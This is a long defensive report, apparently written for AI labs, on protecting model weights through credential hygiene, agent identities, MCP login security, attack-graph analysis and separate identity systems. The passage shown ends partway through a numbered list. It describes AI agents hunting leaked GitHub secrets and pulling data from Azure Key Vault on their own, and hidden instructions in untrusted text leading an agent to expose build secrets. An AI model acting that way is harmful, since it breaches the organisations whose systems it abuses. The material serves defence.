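On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers using ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing defences with AI agents, to search GitHub for leaked secrets that applications use to log in to Entra ID. With such a secret, an agent could log in as the application and do whatever the application was allowed to do in its tenant.

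In one case, an agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies keep encryption keys and other secrets, five minutes after it started searching. Some of its first requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right version, without human help. These details come from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian that draws on Microsoft's research.

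*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) adds that the logins started on 28 October and came from a single IP address. In one case the attackers also took files from Azure storage and misused the victim's Azure AI services. A rule that accepted each application's secret only from its usual addresses would probably have stopped these logins, even though the secrets were still valid.

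State-backed groups use ARTEX as well. In October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reported that the group Storm-0940 had used it to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. The attack led to the abuse of application credentials across Microsoft 365 customers. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names five more, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into telephone companies. Microsoft says ARTEX speeds up what these groups were already doing, including attacks on credentials.

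A security team can't count on noticing a leak and cancelling the key within five minutes. Short-lived credentials protect better against this kind of search, because a one-hour credential that someone publishes by mistake will usually have expired before an agent finds it. They help less against an agent already running on the lab's servers, because it can take each new credential as it arrives.

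### Identities for AI agents

An AI agent that works for a company also needs a machine identity. The company can let the agent act as the employee who started it or give it its own account. On GitHub, some coding agents submit changes under their own accounts. Others help with changes that a person submits, and only a note in those changes identifies the agent.

An agent acting as an employee normally gets all the access that the employee's session or token grants, even if the task needs only a small part of it. The logs may also record all the agent's actions as the employee's, so investigators can't easily tell whether the agent or the employee deleted a file. If the agent has its own account, the lab can give it narrower access and disable it without locking the employee out.

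A separate account creates a different risk. Suppose an evaluation agent can read model weights and anyone at the lab can give it instructions. An employee who isn't allowed to read the weights could ask the agent to copy them. The system should therefore allow an action only if both the agent and the person instructing it have permission:

```
allowed access = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions
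```

The symbol ∩ means the items that appear in both lists. For an agent that runs on a schedule, the lab has to name a responsible person and set the agent's permissions in advance.

Agents shouldn't share credentials. If 50 agents use one key, the logs don't show which agent made a given request, and the lab can't cut off a compromised agent without cutting off the other 49. Giving each task its own short-lived credential avoids both problems.

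The agent's process is also a poor place to keep a secret, because agents read web pages, bug reports and other text that an attacker may have written. Hidden instructions in that text can lead an agent to reveal whatever it can read. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that a tool for running Anthropic's Claude Code in GitHub's build system could expose the build job's secrets when it processed untrusted content. The agent could read an API key stored in its process's settings.

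A safer design puts the key in a separate program called a proxy. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key, and the proxy checks it against the lab's rules, adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who controls the agent can still make any request that the rules allow, much as an intruder can get signatures from a hardware security module without copying its key. But the attacker can't take the key elsewhere, and the lab can stop the requests by disconnecting the agent.

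Agents can also find secrets that nobody meant to give them. Microsoft describes malware called "s1ngularity" that used AI tools already installed on developers' computers to search for secrets, and leaked about 2,000 of them from 225 victims. A lab should run agents in an isolated environment that contains only the files for the task, not on an engineer's laptop with years of old keys.

### Login security on remote tool servers

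Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The agent connects to an MCP server, which gives it tools for tasks such as searching a database or editing a document. Some setup guides tell users to put keys directly in a configuration file. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 worked.

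The servers often have weak logins too. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 possible servers from two search engines for internet-connected devices. They contacted each one and identified 7,973 working MCP servers.

| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
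| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers looked more closely at some of the servers that required no login. Most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database that let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 records.

The researchers then tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, was accepting any return address when a new client program, such as a coding assistant, registered itself. An attacker could register a program with their own address and send someone a login link. If that person logged in and approved the request, the server would send the authorization code to the attacker.

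On 81 servers, a client could skip or weaken PKCE, a check that normally ensures only the program that started a login can use the resulting authorization code. On 72, the consent page didn't show where the code would be sent, so even a careful user couldn't spot a wrong address.

The finding that every server was flawed probably doesn't apply to MCP servers in general. The 119 servers tested are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and all of them allow self-registration, where the most common flaw occurs. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers that have strict company access controls and may be better protected. The 40.55% figure comes from a much larger sample, but it covers only servers that the search engines could find on the public internet.

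Of the 119 servers, 81 also held credentials for another service, which they connected to through OAuth on the user's behalf. A break-in could therefore expose many users' tokens, as it did at Drift. Zhou and colleagues also cite a separate study that found MCP servers commonly reuse a saved login without checking who is calling. If several agents share such a server, one agent could act with the access that another agent's user had approved.

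A lab that runs its own MCP servers can avoid most of these flaws by turning off self-registration and approving each client program in advance. It should require a login even on its internal network, because an intruder who takes over one agent could otherwise use every tool server the agent can reach.

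## Calculating how far one stolen credential or key reaches

Many of the worst thefts took several steps. Storm-0501 went from a local password to a Global Administrator account and from there to the victim's storage. A lab can look for such chains before an attacker does by writing down what each credential gives access to and following the links.

### The reachability model

The calculation uses nodes and rules. A node is anything an attacker can hold or control, such as an account, a key or a system. A rule lists one or more nodes that together give an attacker another node. For example, "help desk → administrator" means whoever controls the help desk's account can take over an administrator's, while "engineer 1 + engineer 2 → build system" means an attacker needs both engineers' logins to control the build system.

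To find how far a stolen credential reaches:

```
start:   S = {the stolen credential}
repeat:  for every rule P → n, if all of P is in S, add n to S
stop:    when a full pass adds nothing new
```

The final set S is the credential's reach. If it contains the weights, the credential is a single point of failure for them.

*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) used rules of this kind to analyse company networks. An older tool, which tracked the state of the whole network at every step, took about 15 minutes and ten million links to describe ten machines. The paper's method handled 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time. It is fast partly because it assumes that attackers never lose access they have gained. This assumption is too pessimistic for a cookie, which the company can cancel, but correct for copied weights.

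### A small lab, worked by hand

Suppose a lab has ten nodes and these rules:

```
help desk         →  administrator
administrator     →  help desk, engineer 1, engineer 2
signing key       →  administrator
engineer 1        →  build system, documents
engineer 2        →  build system, documents
build system      →  storage role
storage role      →  weights
summariser token  →  documents
```

The help desk can reset an administrator's second factor, and an administrator can reset anyone's. Someone with the identity provider's signing key can forge an administrator's login. Either of two engineers can change what the build system runs. The build system tests each new release on the real model, so it can use the storage role, which can read the weights. The summariser token belongs to an outside application that reads the lab's documents.

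An attacker who takes over the help desk's account gets this far:

| Pass | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Administrator |
| 2 | Engineer 1 and engineer 2 |
| 3 | Build system and documents |
| 4 | Storage role |
| 5 | Weights |
| 6 | Nothing new, so the calculation stops |

Repeating this for the other starting points shows that seven of the nine lead to the weights, all except the summariser token and the documents.

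### Adding two-person approval

The lab now requires both engineers to approve every change to what the build system runs:

```
engineer 1 + engineer 2  →  build system
```

With two-person approval, an attacker can no longer reach the weights through one engineer's account. An attacker who compromises the help desk, the administrator or the signing key still can, because any of these gives access to both engineers' accounts. Two-person approval therefore does little against an intruder in the identity provider if both people log in through it.

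So the lab adds another check. Before the build system can use the storage role, two approvers have to consent with security keys that they registered directly with the weights environment:

```
build system + approver 1 + approver 2  →  storage role
```

The administrator can't reset these keys, so an attacker who starts from the help desk now gets no further than the build system. The storage role is the only single point of failure left. A thief without that role needs both approvers' keys and a way into the build system. The role remains a single point of failure because something has to be able to read the weights, but the lab can give it short-lived credentials that work only inside the weights environment.

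### A forgotten recovery path

Suppose an approver who loses a security key can register a new one through a link sent to their work email. Somebody set this up during testing and forgot about it. An administrator can get into both approvers' mailboxes, which adds a rule:

```
administrator  →  approver 1, approver 2
```

The help desk, the administrator and the signing key can each reach the weights again.

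| Stolen item | Original lab | Both engineers approve changes | Two approvers added | Email recovery left on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk, administrator or signing key | Reaches the weights | Reaches the weights | Stops | Reaches the weights |
| One engineer's login | Reaches the weights | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Build system | Reaches the weights | Reaches the weights | Stops | Stops |
| Storage role | Reaches the weights | Reaches the weights | Reaches the weights | Reaches the weights |
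| Summariser token or documents | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Personal accounts have the same problem. *User account access graphs* (2019) introduced a formal way to map a person's accounts, devices and recovery methods together. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, used such maps to rate Google and Apple accounts. If a login needs several methods at once, the strongest sets the account's rating, but if a user can choose between methods, the weakest does. In one of their examples, a person can log in with a memorised password plus a tablet or phone, or recover the account with the phone:

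(memory and (tablet or phone)) or phone = (memory and tablet) or phone

The account appears to need two factors, but the phone alone is enough to get in. Büttner and Gruschka use the formula to measure the risk of being locked out, but it also shows how someone who steals the phone could access the account.

Removing every recovery path would make lockouts more likely. The lab could instead give each approver a spare key and require two other approvers to consent to any replacement. Neither measure adds a route that an attacker could complete with one stolen credential or key.

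### Shared causes

The graph shows whether a route exists but not how likely an attacker is to complete it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker takes over the corporate identity system with a probability of 0.10 a year and gets through a second gate, such as the approvers' keys, with a probability of 0.02. If the two are independent, the chance that both fall is:

0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or about once in 500 years

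Now suppose that one corporate compromise in ten also opens the second gate. In the other nine, the gate still falls with its own probability of 0.02:

0.10 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.0118, or about once in 85 years

The risk is about six times higher, although neither system is individually weaker. For example, the approvers might use their keys on laptops that corporate administrators manage, or both gates might run on a cloud platform with a flaw that affects every customer. An intruder in the corporate system can also learn who the approvers are and how they work, so one in ten may be too low.

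| Change | Yearly chance that both fall |
|---|---|
| None | 1.18% |
| Halve the second gate's own probability, to 0.01 | 1.09% |
| Halve the shared cases, to one in twenty | 0.69% |
| Halve corporate compromises, to 0.05 a year | 0.59% |

Strengthening the second gate hardly helps, because shared causes account for about 85% of the risk. Halving corporate compromises helps most, but is probably the hardest of the three in a company with many employees and applications. Nobody has good figures for these probabilities, so looking for the shared causes is more useful. The lab can add each one to the graph as a node, such as "laptop management → approver 1, approver 2", and recompute.

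### Tools that compute these graphs

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) mapped an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. It found that an attacker who compromised almost any machine could use the accounts of whoever was logged in to compromise many others, which it called an identity snowball attack. The Heat-ray software proposed a few changes at a time and learned from the ones an administrator rejected. In a few hours, this process identified changes that would cut by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could reach a large part of the organisation.

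BloodHound, released in 2016 and now developed by the security company SpecterOps, made this kind of analysis common for Active Directory. Both attackers and defenders use it. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites a 2025 report in which about 70% of users in the networks surveyed had at least one path to the most privileged accounts and systems.

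BloodHound looks for paths made of links, each from one node to one other node. If the service desk can reset Bob's password, there is a link from the service desk to Bob. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* explains that an account needs two replication permissions to copy a domain's password hashes, so BloodHound adds a single link for each account that has both. A single link can't represent two-person approval, because it involves two separate accounts. A lab would have to check two-person approval rules separately or use a more general graph, such as the one in *SPEAR* (2025), where several nodes can jointly set the conditions for an attack.

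In 2026, SpecterOps extended BloodHound to several systems that an AI lab is likely to use. SpecterOps' *Attack Paths Don’t Stop at Identity Providers* (2026) follows an engineer, Cynthia, who needs broad access to code on GitHub. She logs in to GitHub through Okta, which gets her account from Active Directory. Every ordinary user in Active Directory has an attack path to her account. An attacker who compromises any employee's account can therefore reach sensitive code, even though each team made reasonable decisions.

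Some links are hard to guess from the name of a role. SpecterOps' *Discovering Unexpected Okta Attack Paths with BloodHound* (2026) reports that Okta's Read-Only Administrators can read the existing secrets of applications that hold full administrator rights. Someone with that role could log in as such an application and take control of the tenant. Okta told SpecterOps that this was intentional and not a security issue. If a lab that uses Okta has such an application, its calculation should therefore include a rule that any read-only administrator can become a full one.

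SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) announced coverage of Amazon's cloud. The coverage includes more than 150 kinds of relationship, such as who can read a storage bucket or decrypt data with a particular key. It does not yet include Amazon's registry for container images, the packaged software that servers run. This gap matters to a lab because anyone who can replace an image may be able to run their own code alongside the model weights.

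Permissions in Amazon's cloud are especially hard to trace because some let their holder gain others. In the 2019 Capital One breach, the attacker used one server's role to take on another role that could read storage, and exposed more than 100 million customer records. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023) condenses over 14,000 Amazon operations into 219 templates for how permissions spread. Their tool applies the templates repeatedly until it finds no new permissions.

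| Tool | Missed in 500 synthetic cases | Missed in two real company configurations |
|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0 |
| PMapper | 12% | 2 |
| Pacu | 20% | 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 2 |

TAC's developers built the synthetic cases from documented attack methods, so the perfect score shows only good coverage of known routes. The result on real configurations is more worrying for users of the older tools, although it rests on only two cases. Both contained chains of five or more steps, which a person reading the settings would also miss.

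A finished map of every route to the weights would be valuable to a thief. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because the data was so sensitive. *TAC* also describes a version for outside auditors, who ask the customer about individual permissions instead of copying them all. This version missed 27% of the synthetic cases when auditors could ask up to 100 questions. Attackers who get inside can also build their own map. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a graph that AI penetration-testing agents can query once to list every identity that can reach a key asset.

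Defenders who know the routes still have to choose which links to cut. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that finding the best set to cut is computationally hard in general, though the typical structure of Active Directory makes it easier. Ngo adds that staff may need some of the permissions an algorithm selects for removal.

### What the graphs leave out

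A graph's accuracy depends on the data behind it. Paths appear and disappear as administrators log in to different machines during the day, but Ngo finds that most research models assume a fixed network. BloodHound may show a route that a firewall blocks, because its collector can't read firewall rules (Robbins, 2025, *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*). Tools for Amazon's cloud have to imitate Amazon's permission logic, and Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* says this is impossible in some edge cases. BloodHound leaves out Okta's automated workflows because Okta has no documented way to export them, although whoever controls one may be able to act as an administrator in another system. MulVAL, the system that Ou and colleagues built on, lacked support for attacks through the software supply chain, to which a lab's build system is exposed. Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025)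 address this gap in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*.

No tool can include a flaw that nobody has found. Before July 2025, a map of an Entra ID tenant would not have shown that an attacker in any other tenant could impersonate its administrators. A lab can partly make up for this by assuming that each vendor in turn has failed, adding a rule that lets an attacker move from that vendor to everything it controls, and checking whether the attacker could then reach the weights.

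Persuasion is also hard to represent. BloodHound can show that the service desk is able to reset Bob's password, but not whether a caller could talk someone there into doing it. Büttner and Gruschka left Apple's customer-service recovery out of their graphs for a similar reason. The cautious approach is to assume that the caller succeeds. Under that assumption, a caller with no stolen credential could reach the weights in the original ten-node lab. Even the version with two approvers fails if both approve a release without noticing that it is malicious.

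Permission data also doesn't show credentials that people have pasted into documents. Suppose the lab has two approvers and no email recovery, and an engineer pastes a long-lived key for the storage role into a shared document. If the key works from anywhere, this adds the rule "documents → storage role". An attacker with the summariser token or either engineer's login can now reach the weights. The number of single points of failure rises from one to eight without any change to permissions.

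## A separate identity system for the systems that hold weights

A lab can cut most of the routes from its corporate accounts to its model weights by giving the weights environment its own identity system. Each further step in separating the two systems costs more money and slows researchers down, so how far to separate them depends on which attackers the lab wants to stop.

### Four designs

The options, from least to most separate, are:

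- Corporate provider with extra checks: researchers use their ordinary accounts, but the corporate identity provider demands a fresh login with a security key, a managed laptop and a second person's approval before it lets them into the weights environment.
- Second tenant: the lab opens another tenant with the same vendor, gives it different administrators and configures it not to trust the first.
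- Separate provider: the lab uses another vendor or runs its own software, with its own administrators, laptops and signing keys.
- Isolated system: the lab runs a small identity provider on a network with no connection to the outside world.

The table shows whether an attacker who has broken something on the corporate side could then get into the weights environment.

| What the attacker has | Corporate provider with extra checks | Second tenant | Separate provider | Isolated system |
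|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's stolen session | Not without a fresh login, though malware can wait for one | No | No | No |
| A rogue corporate administrator | Yes, by changing the checks | No | No | No |
| The signing key for corporate logins | Yes, by forging logins for both people | Yes, if the vendor signs for both tenants with that key | No | No |
| A flaw across the corporate vendor's platform | Yes | Probably | No, unless the weights are on that vendor's cloud | No |
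| A stolen integration token | Only if it can change access rules or code | Only if it can change code that runs there | Only if it can change code that runs there | Only if staff approve the altered code and carry it in |

A second tenant with the same provider protects against stolen sessions and rogue administrators, which are much more common than stolen signing keys. A separate provider also protects against the rarer failures, but only for logins. RAND lists ChaosDB, an attack on Microsoft's Azure cloud that let outsiders take over customers' accounts. If the weights are on a platform with a flaw like that, a login system from another vendor may not help.

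No design does much about tokens that can change code, so the lab still needs code review and signing.

The separate identity system has its own administrators and signing key, so it can fail in all the same ways as the main one. If it runs on an isolated network, an attacker has to get onto that network before exploiting any weakness in the system, but security updates also take longer to arrive.

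### Rules that keep the systems apart

Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* gives the general principle that nobody should be able to control a more sensitive layer of systems from a less sensitive one, whether through an attack or by abusing a legitimate process. Abuse of legitimate processes is harder to prevent, because people set them up for good reasons and then forget them.

The most important rule is that the weights environment must not accept logins from the corporate identity provider. Letting researchers log in with their work accounts would save them a little time, but it would give anyone who controls the corporate provider access to every account in the weights environment.

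Microsoft used to recommend a similar separation for Active Directory, in which a company kept its most powerful accounts in a dedicated group of domains called an administrative forest. Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests* describes a one-way trust that let administrators' accounts work in the ordinary forest but didn't let ordinary accounts work in the administrative one. A weights environment and the corporate network should have no trust in either direction, because the environment's accounts have no reason to work in the corporate network and even a one-way trust between domains exposes both.

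The two systems also need separate account recovery. If an approver can replace a lost security key through corporate email or the corporate help desk, the separation fails. RAND's interviewees worried about "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations or the legal department reach every encryption key in an emergency or for compliance. The weights environment needs its own emergency accounts that corporate staff cannot activate.

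Device management is easier to overlook. In 2022, an attacker who had tricked an Uber employee used the stolen credentials to enter the company's portal for SentinelOne, a security product, and ran code on more machines. If a lab manages its weights laptops through the same portal as its other laptops, an intruder in that portal could run code on the weights laptops and wait for a researcher to log in. The weights laptops need their own installation of device management and security tools, with administrators who log in through the weights environment. The corporate security team can still get copies of the logs.

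People shouldn't use their weights accounts on ordinary machines either. The intruders who attacked the Sands casino company broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior engineer's credentials there, and used them to reach the rest of the network. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* recommends technical restrictions that stop the most powerful administrators from logging in to ordinary servers and workstations. It also gives two accounts to people who need both levels of access. Appointing different administrators for a weights environment would be better, because a rogue administrator with two accounts can abuse both.

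Finally, the lab has to enrol people separately, because if the weights environment copies its user list from the corporate directory, anyone who can edit that directory can add a user. Two existing staff members should check each new person's identity in person, register their security key and record who approved the account.

### Releasing the decryption key

The lab should also encrypt the weights, so that logging in isn't enough to read them. A separate key service holds the decryption key and releases it only after two people approve:

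1. A researcher logs in through the identity provider and asks to start a job that needs the weights.
2. The job sends the key service a request that names the program, the machines and an end time.
3. Two approvers read the request and sign it with their security keys.
4. The key service checks both signatures against public keys that it stores itself. It also checks that the approvers are two different people and that neither made the request.
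5. The service encrypts the decryption key so that only the named machines can read it, and sends it to them.

An approved request might contain these fields:

```
{
  "action": "decrypt-weights",
  "requester": "24817",
  "program": "(hash of the approved program)",
  "machines": "inference-cluster-2",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1797066000,
  "approvals": ["(signature 1)", "(signature 2)"]
}
```

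The key service doesn't rely on the identity provider to identify the approvers, so an attacker who controls the provider can complete step 1 as anyone but can't produce the signatures in step 3. This makes the check useful in all four designs, and even a lab that keeps its corporate provider can use it to stop a forged login from exposing the weights.

The check works only if approvers read the requests carefully. If 2,000 inference servers each restarted once a week and needed approval to reload the weights, the approvers would get about 12 requests an hour, day and night, and would soon stop reading them. The approval in the example above therefore covers one program on one cluster for a week. But an intruder who takes over one of those machines may be able to read the weights until the approval expires, or even later if they have already copied the key.

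### Identity measures at each security level

RAND's five security levels include these measures for identity:

| Level | Logging in | Access to the weights | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Single sign-on, with a text message or app as the usual second factor | Only relevant groups of employees; a log of who had access and when | Encrypted weights, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Hardware security keys, used for every sensitive action or again after about 60 seconds | Only from the internal network or a VPN | Weights only on servers; decryption keys in a key management system |
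| SL3 | Permissions that people have to renew periodically | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; strict limits on how many people have each kind of access | Dedicated machines for weights and their keys; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Random passwords and keys with at least 128 bits of randomness | At least 24 hours of review before a change to the weights interface takes effect | Physically separate weight storage; four independent layers |
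| SL5 | No way to recover a lost key | Nobody interacts with the system alone | A completely isolated network or special sealed hardware; eight independent layers |

The 24-hour review at SL4 deals with a weakness in two-person approval. An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers could propose a malicious change overnight from one and approve it from the other. The delay gives other employees a chance to notice and block it.

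RAND does not list a separate identity provider at any level. At SL1 it recommends reducing the number of ways to log in, which might seem like a reason not to add one. But from SL3 it requires independent layers, meaning that each should hold even if all the others fail completely. Two layers that both accept a corporate login don't meet that definition, since a forged login opens both. A lab therefore probably needs at least one check outside the corporate provider to reach SL3.

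Some of RAND's other limits also depend on who can create accounts. One option at SL3 lets approved researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits how much data each researcher can take out per month. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte each and a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts. If an attacker used all 50 quotas, copying a one-terabyte model would take 20 months. If the attacker could create another 950 accounts, it would take one month.

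The theft could be faster, because a copy with only four bits per weight may still perform well, according to RAND. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the thief needs only a quarter of the data and could take it in five months with 50 accounts, or about eight days with 1,000. The server that holds the weights should therefore itself enforce one fixed limit across all accounts, instead of giving a quota to every account that the identity provider recognises.

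Weights are easier to separate than research secrets, such as a cheaper way to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these secrets. It describes a fictional lab with ordinary single sign-on and no internal divisions, where an attacker with one employee's credentials can read every team's research.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing the research into compartments. At the third of their five levels, administrators' rights expire automatically, and the most sensitive keys are split between several parties. At the fourth, nobody can open the most sensitive material alone, and each compartment has its own encryption keys and, where feasible, its own key management. The fifth adds different suppliers for the most sensitive compartments, such as different vendors or cloud tenants. The researchers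 list vendors and tenants as alternatives, but different vendors offer more protection than different tenants against a platform-wide flaw.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published an early draft of a standard for SL5, the highest security level. The task force is a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

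*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts a lab's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network can link several buildings through encrypted lines. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold only the systems that need to read the weights, such as those for training and inference. Each enclave stays in one building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so a thief who defeats every other control still can't copy the weights fast enough to be useful. AI models that run research experiments do so outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges.

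The draft also requires two people to approve certain actions, which it calls dual authorisation. Each lab decides which actions need it, with an emphasis on those that involve the weights or the keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a custodian vetted at the highest of five levels.

Thiergart and colleagues allow two ways to enforce this. One is a workflow, in which software counts the approvals before it acts. Someone who can change that software may be able to skip the count. The other is split knowledge, in which no single person has the whole key. A short example with an eight-digit key shows how it works:

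```
key:      10110010
share A:  01101100    (chosen at random)
share B:  11011110    (1 wherever the key and share A differ)
```

Comparing the two shares digit by digit recovers the key, which in practice has 128 or 256 digits. A person with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely. If either person loses their share, the key is lost, so a lab would probably choose a scheme in which any two of several shares are enough to recover it. The machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, so it should combine them inside protected hardware.

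The draft relies on hardware to identify machines. Each AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs models, leaves the factory with a secret key that its host computer can't read. When the chip starts, it records which firmware it has loaded and signs the record. Another system can check the signature before sending the chip anything sensitive, and chips check each other before exchanging data. A key service could use this check in step 5 above to send the decryption key only to a genuine chip with approved firmware.

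This makes the chip's manufacturer a kind of identity provider. The chips accept any firmware the manufacturer has signed, so an attacker with its signing key could write firmware that turns off the protections. This could affect many labs if they use the same chips. A lab can reduce the risk by accepting only the exact firmware versions it has tested. Today's hardware also falls short of the draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of these protections, and that commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks.

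The draft's section on identification and authentication contains only one control, which covers accelerators. It has no rules on how people should log in, because the draft is limited to measures that labs have to start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip designs. The full standard will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information.

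The draft adapts a catalogue of security controls from NIST (2020), but it doesn't yet adapt the one control and three enhancements that NIST added in November 2023 on identity providers, signing keys and the checking of tokens. The task force can use these when it gets to logins. A lab that follows the draft will have to run its own identity provider, because the draft's network has no outside connections and can't reach one in the cloud.

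### What separation costs

Microsoft's administrative forest is a discouraging precedent. The company's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* now calls it a legacy approach and a custom configuration, and recommends a different strategy by default. Mar-Elia, of the identity security company Semperis, calls the design clunky. Many management tools worked poorly or not at all across the forest boundary, and companies had to maintain a second set of servers for a fairly modest gain.

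A weights environment avoids part of this problem. The administrative forest existed to manage the rest of the company, so its tools had to cross the boundary constantly, whereas a weights environment manages only its own machines. Separation also helps more when a loss would be permanent. But a separate identity provider still takes real work to maintain, and a neglected one could be worse than a well-run corporate one.

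#### Slower research

Most of the delay comes from isolating the enclaves, not from a second login. The draft bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so a researcher can't try a few lines of code on the real weights and look at the result. Enclaves also can't connect to each other over a network, and large transfers between them must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. They speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of drives a day.

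A separate identity provider without an isolated network takes up much less of researchers' time. If a researcher logs in to it five times a day and each login takes an extra minute, that is about 1% of an eight-hour day.

Experts disagree about whether the stricter measures are worth it. In RAND's interviews, the most controversial were the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some experts thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow down the most capable states.

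#### Accounts that drift apart

With two directories, staff have to record every departure twice. Suppose 200 people have weights accounts, 40 of them leave or change jobs each year, and staff forget to close one account in twenty. The lab then leaves two accounts open each year that it should have closed. RAND's rule that people must renew their permissions limits the damage. With a 30-day renewal period, a forgotten account lasts at most 30 days.

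The lab could also let its personnel system disable accounts on the systems that hold weights, but never create or reactivate them. An intruder in the corporate network could then lock researchers out, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't expose the weights.

#### Secrets that staff carry across

People who work in two systems sometimes move passwords and files between them. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, the attacker exploited an old flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's password as they typed it, and used it to reach sensitive company material. Security keys remove this particular risk because they leave no reusable password to record.

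Files are harder to control. If it takes a day to get a chart out of the weights environment, someone will photograph the screen. A quick, approved way to export small results, with a size limit and a log, is probably safer than a strict ban on exports.

#### Insiders

A separate identity system does little to stop misuse by people who are supposed to have access. It may even make a rogue administrator harder to catch, because fewer colleagues on a small team might notice. Two-person approval helps, especially when there are few approvers. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of winning over any given approver, independently of the others. The chance of winning over at least two in a year is about 1.7% with 20 approvers and about 0.15% with six. The real chances could be higher, since one corrupt approver may help recruit another.

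RAND's limits at SL3 are looser than this. They allow up to 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough to counter the most capable states, and think labs may need government help.

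### Which design suits which attacker

| Attacker to keep out | Suitable design | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual hackers and opportunistic groups (SL1 and SL2) | Corporate provider with extra checks | Anyone who takes over a corporate administrator |
| Major criminal groups and insiders (SL3) | Second tenant, with a key service outside the vendor's control | Two corrupt approvers, or malicious code that they approve |
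| State-backed groups (SL4) | Separate provider, with physically separate weight storage | Compromised suppliers and recruited staff |
| The most capable states' top-priority operations (SL5) | Isolated system, with identity built into the hardware | Compromised chips, recruited staff and flaws that nobody has found |

The choice is closest at SL3. Mollema found the Actor token flaw on his own, so a criminal group might find a similar one. But if a key management service outside the vendor's control protects the weights, such a flaw gives the attacker only encrypted files. A second tenant is also cheaper to run, because the lab's staff already know the software. The case for a second tenant is weaker against state-backed groups, since Storm-0558 has already used a stolen Microsoft signing key.

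An isolated system can't serve the public, because customers have to reach the model over the internet. RAND proposes sealed hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, but in 2024 it knew of no working example. Until such hardware exists, a lab that sells access to its models would need a separate identity provider for the systems that serve customers. It could reserve the isolated network for training and for its most sensitive models.

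*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that unless labs change course, they will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Secure buildings and suitable chips take years, but a lab could set up a key service and a separate identity provider much sooner. If it runs that provider on its own servers, it can later move the same software onto an isolated network, which it can't do with a second cloud tenant.

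## What AI companies disclose and what intrusions have reached

Outsiders can't easily tell how well an AI company separates access to its model weights from its everyday logins, because companies publish outlines of their controls but leave out many of the details that matter most. Reports of intrusions reveal a few of those details.

### Published controls at OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2024, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* described the systems on which the company trained its models. They ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and their "identity foundation" was Entra ID. OpenAI used it to demand extra verification when a new session looked risky and to detect unusual logins. Put together, the controls suggest that a researcher who needed to read model weights went through roughly these steps:

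1. The researcher connected to the research network through a VPN and logged in.
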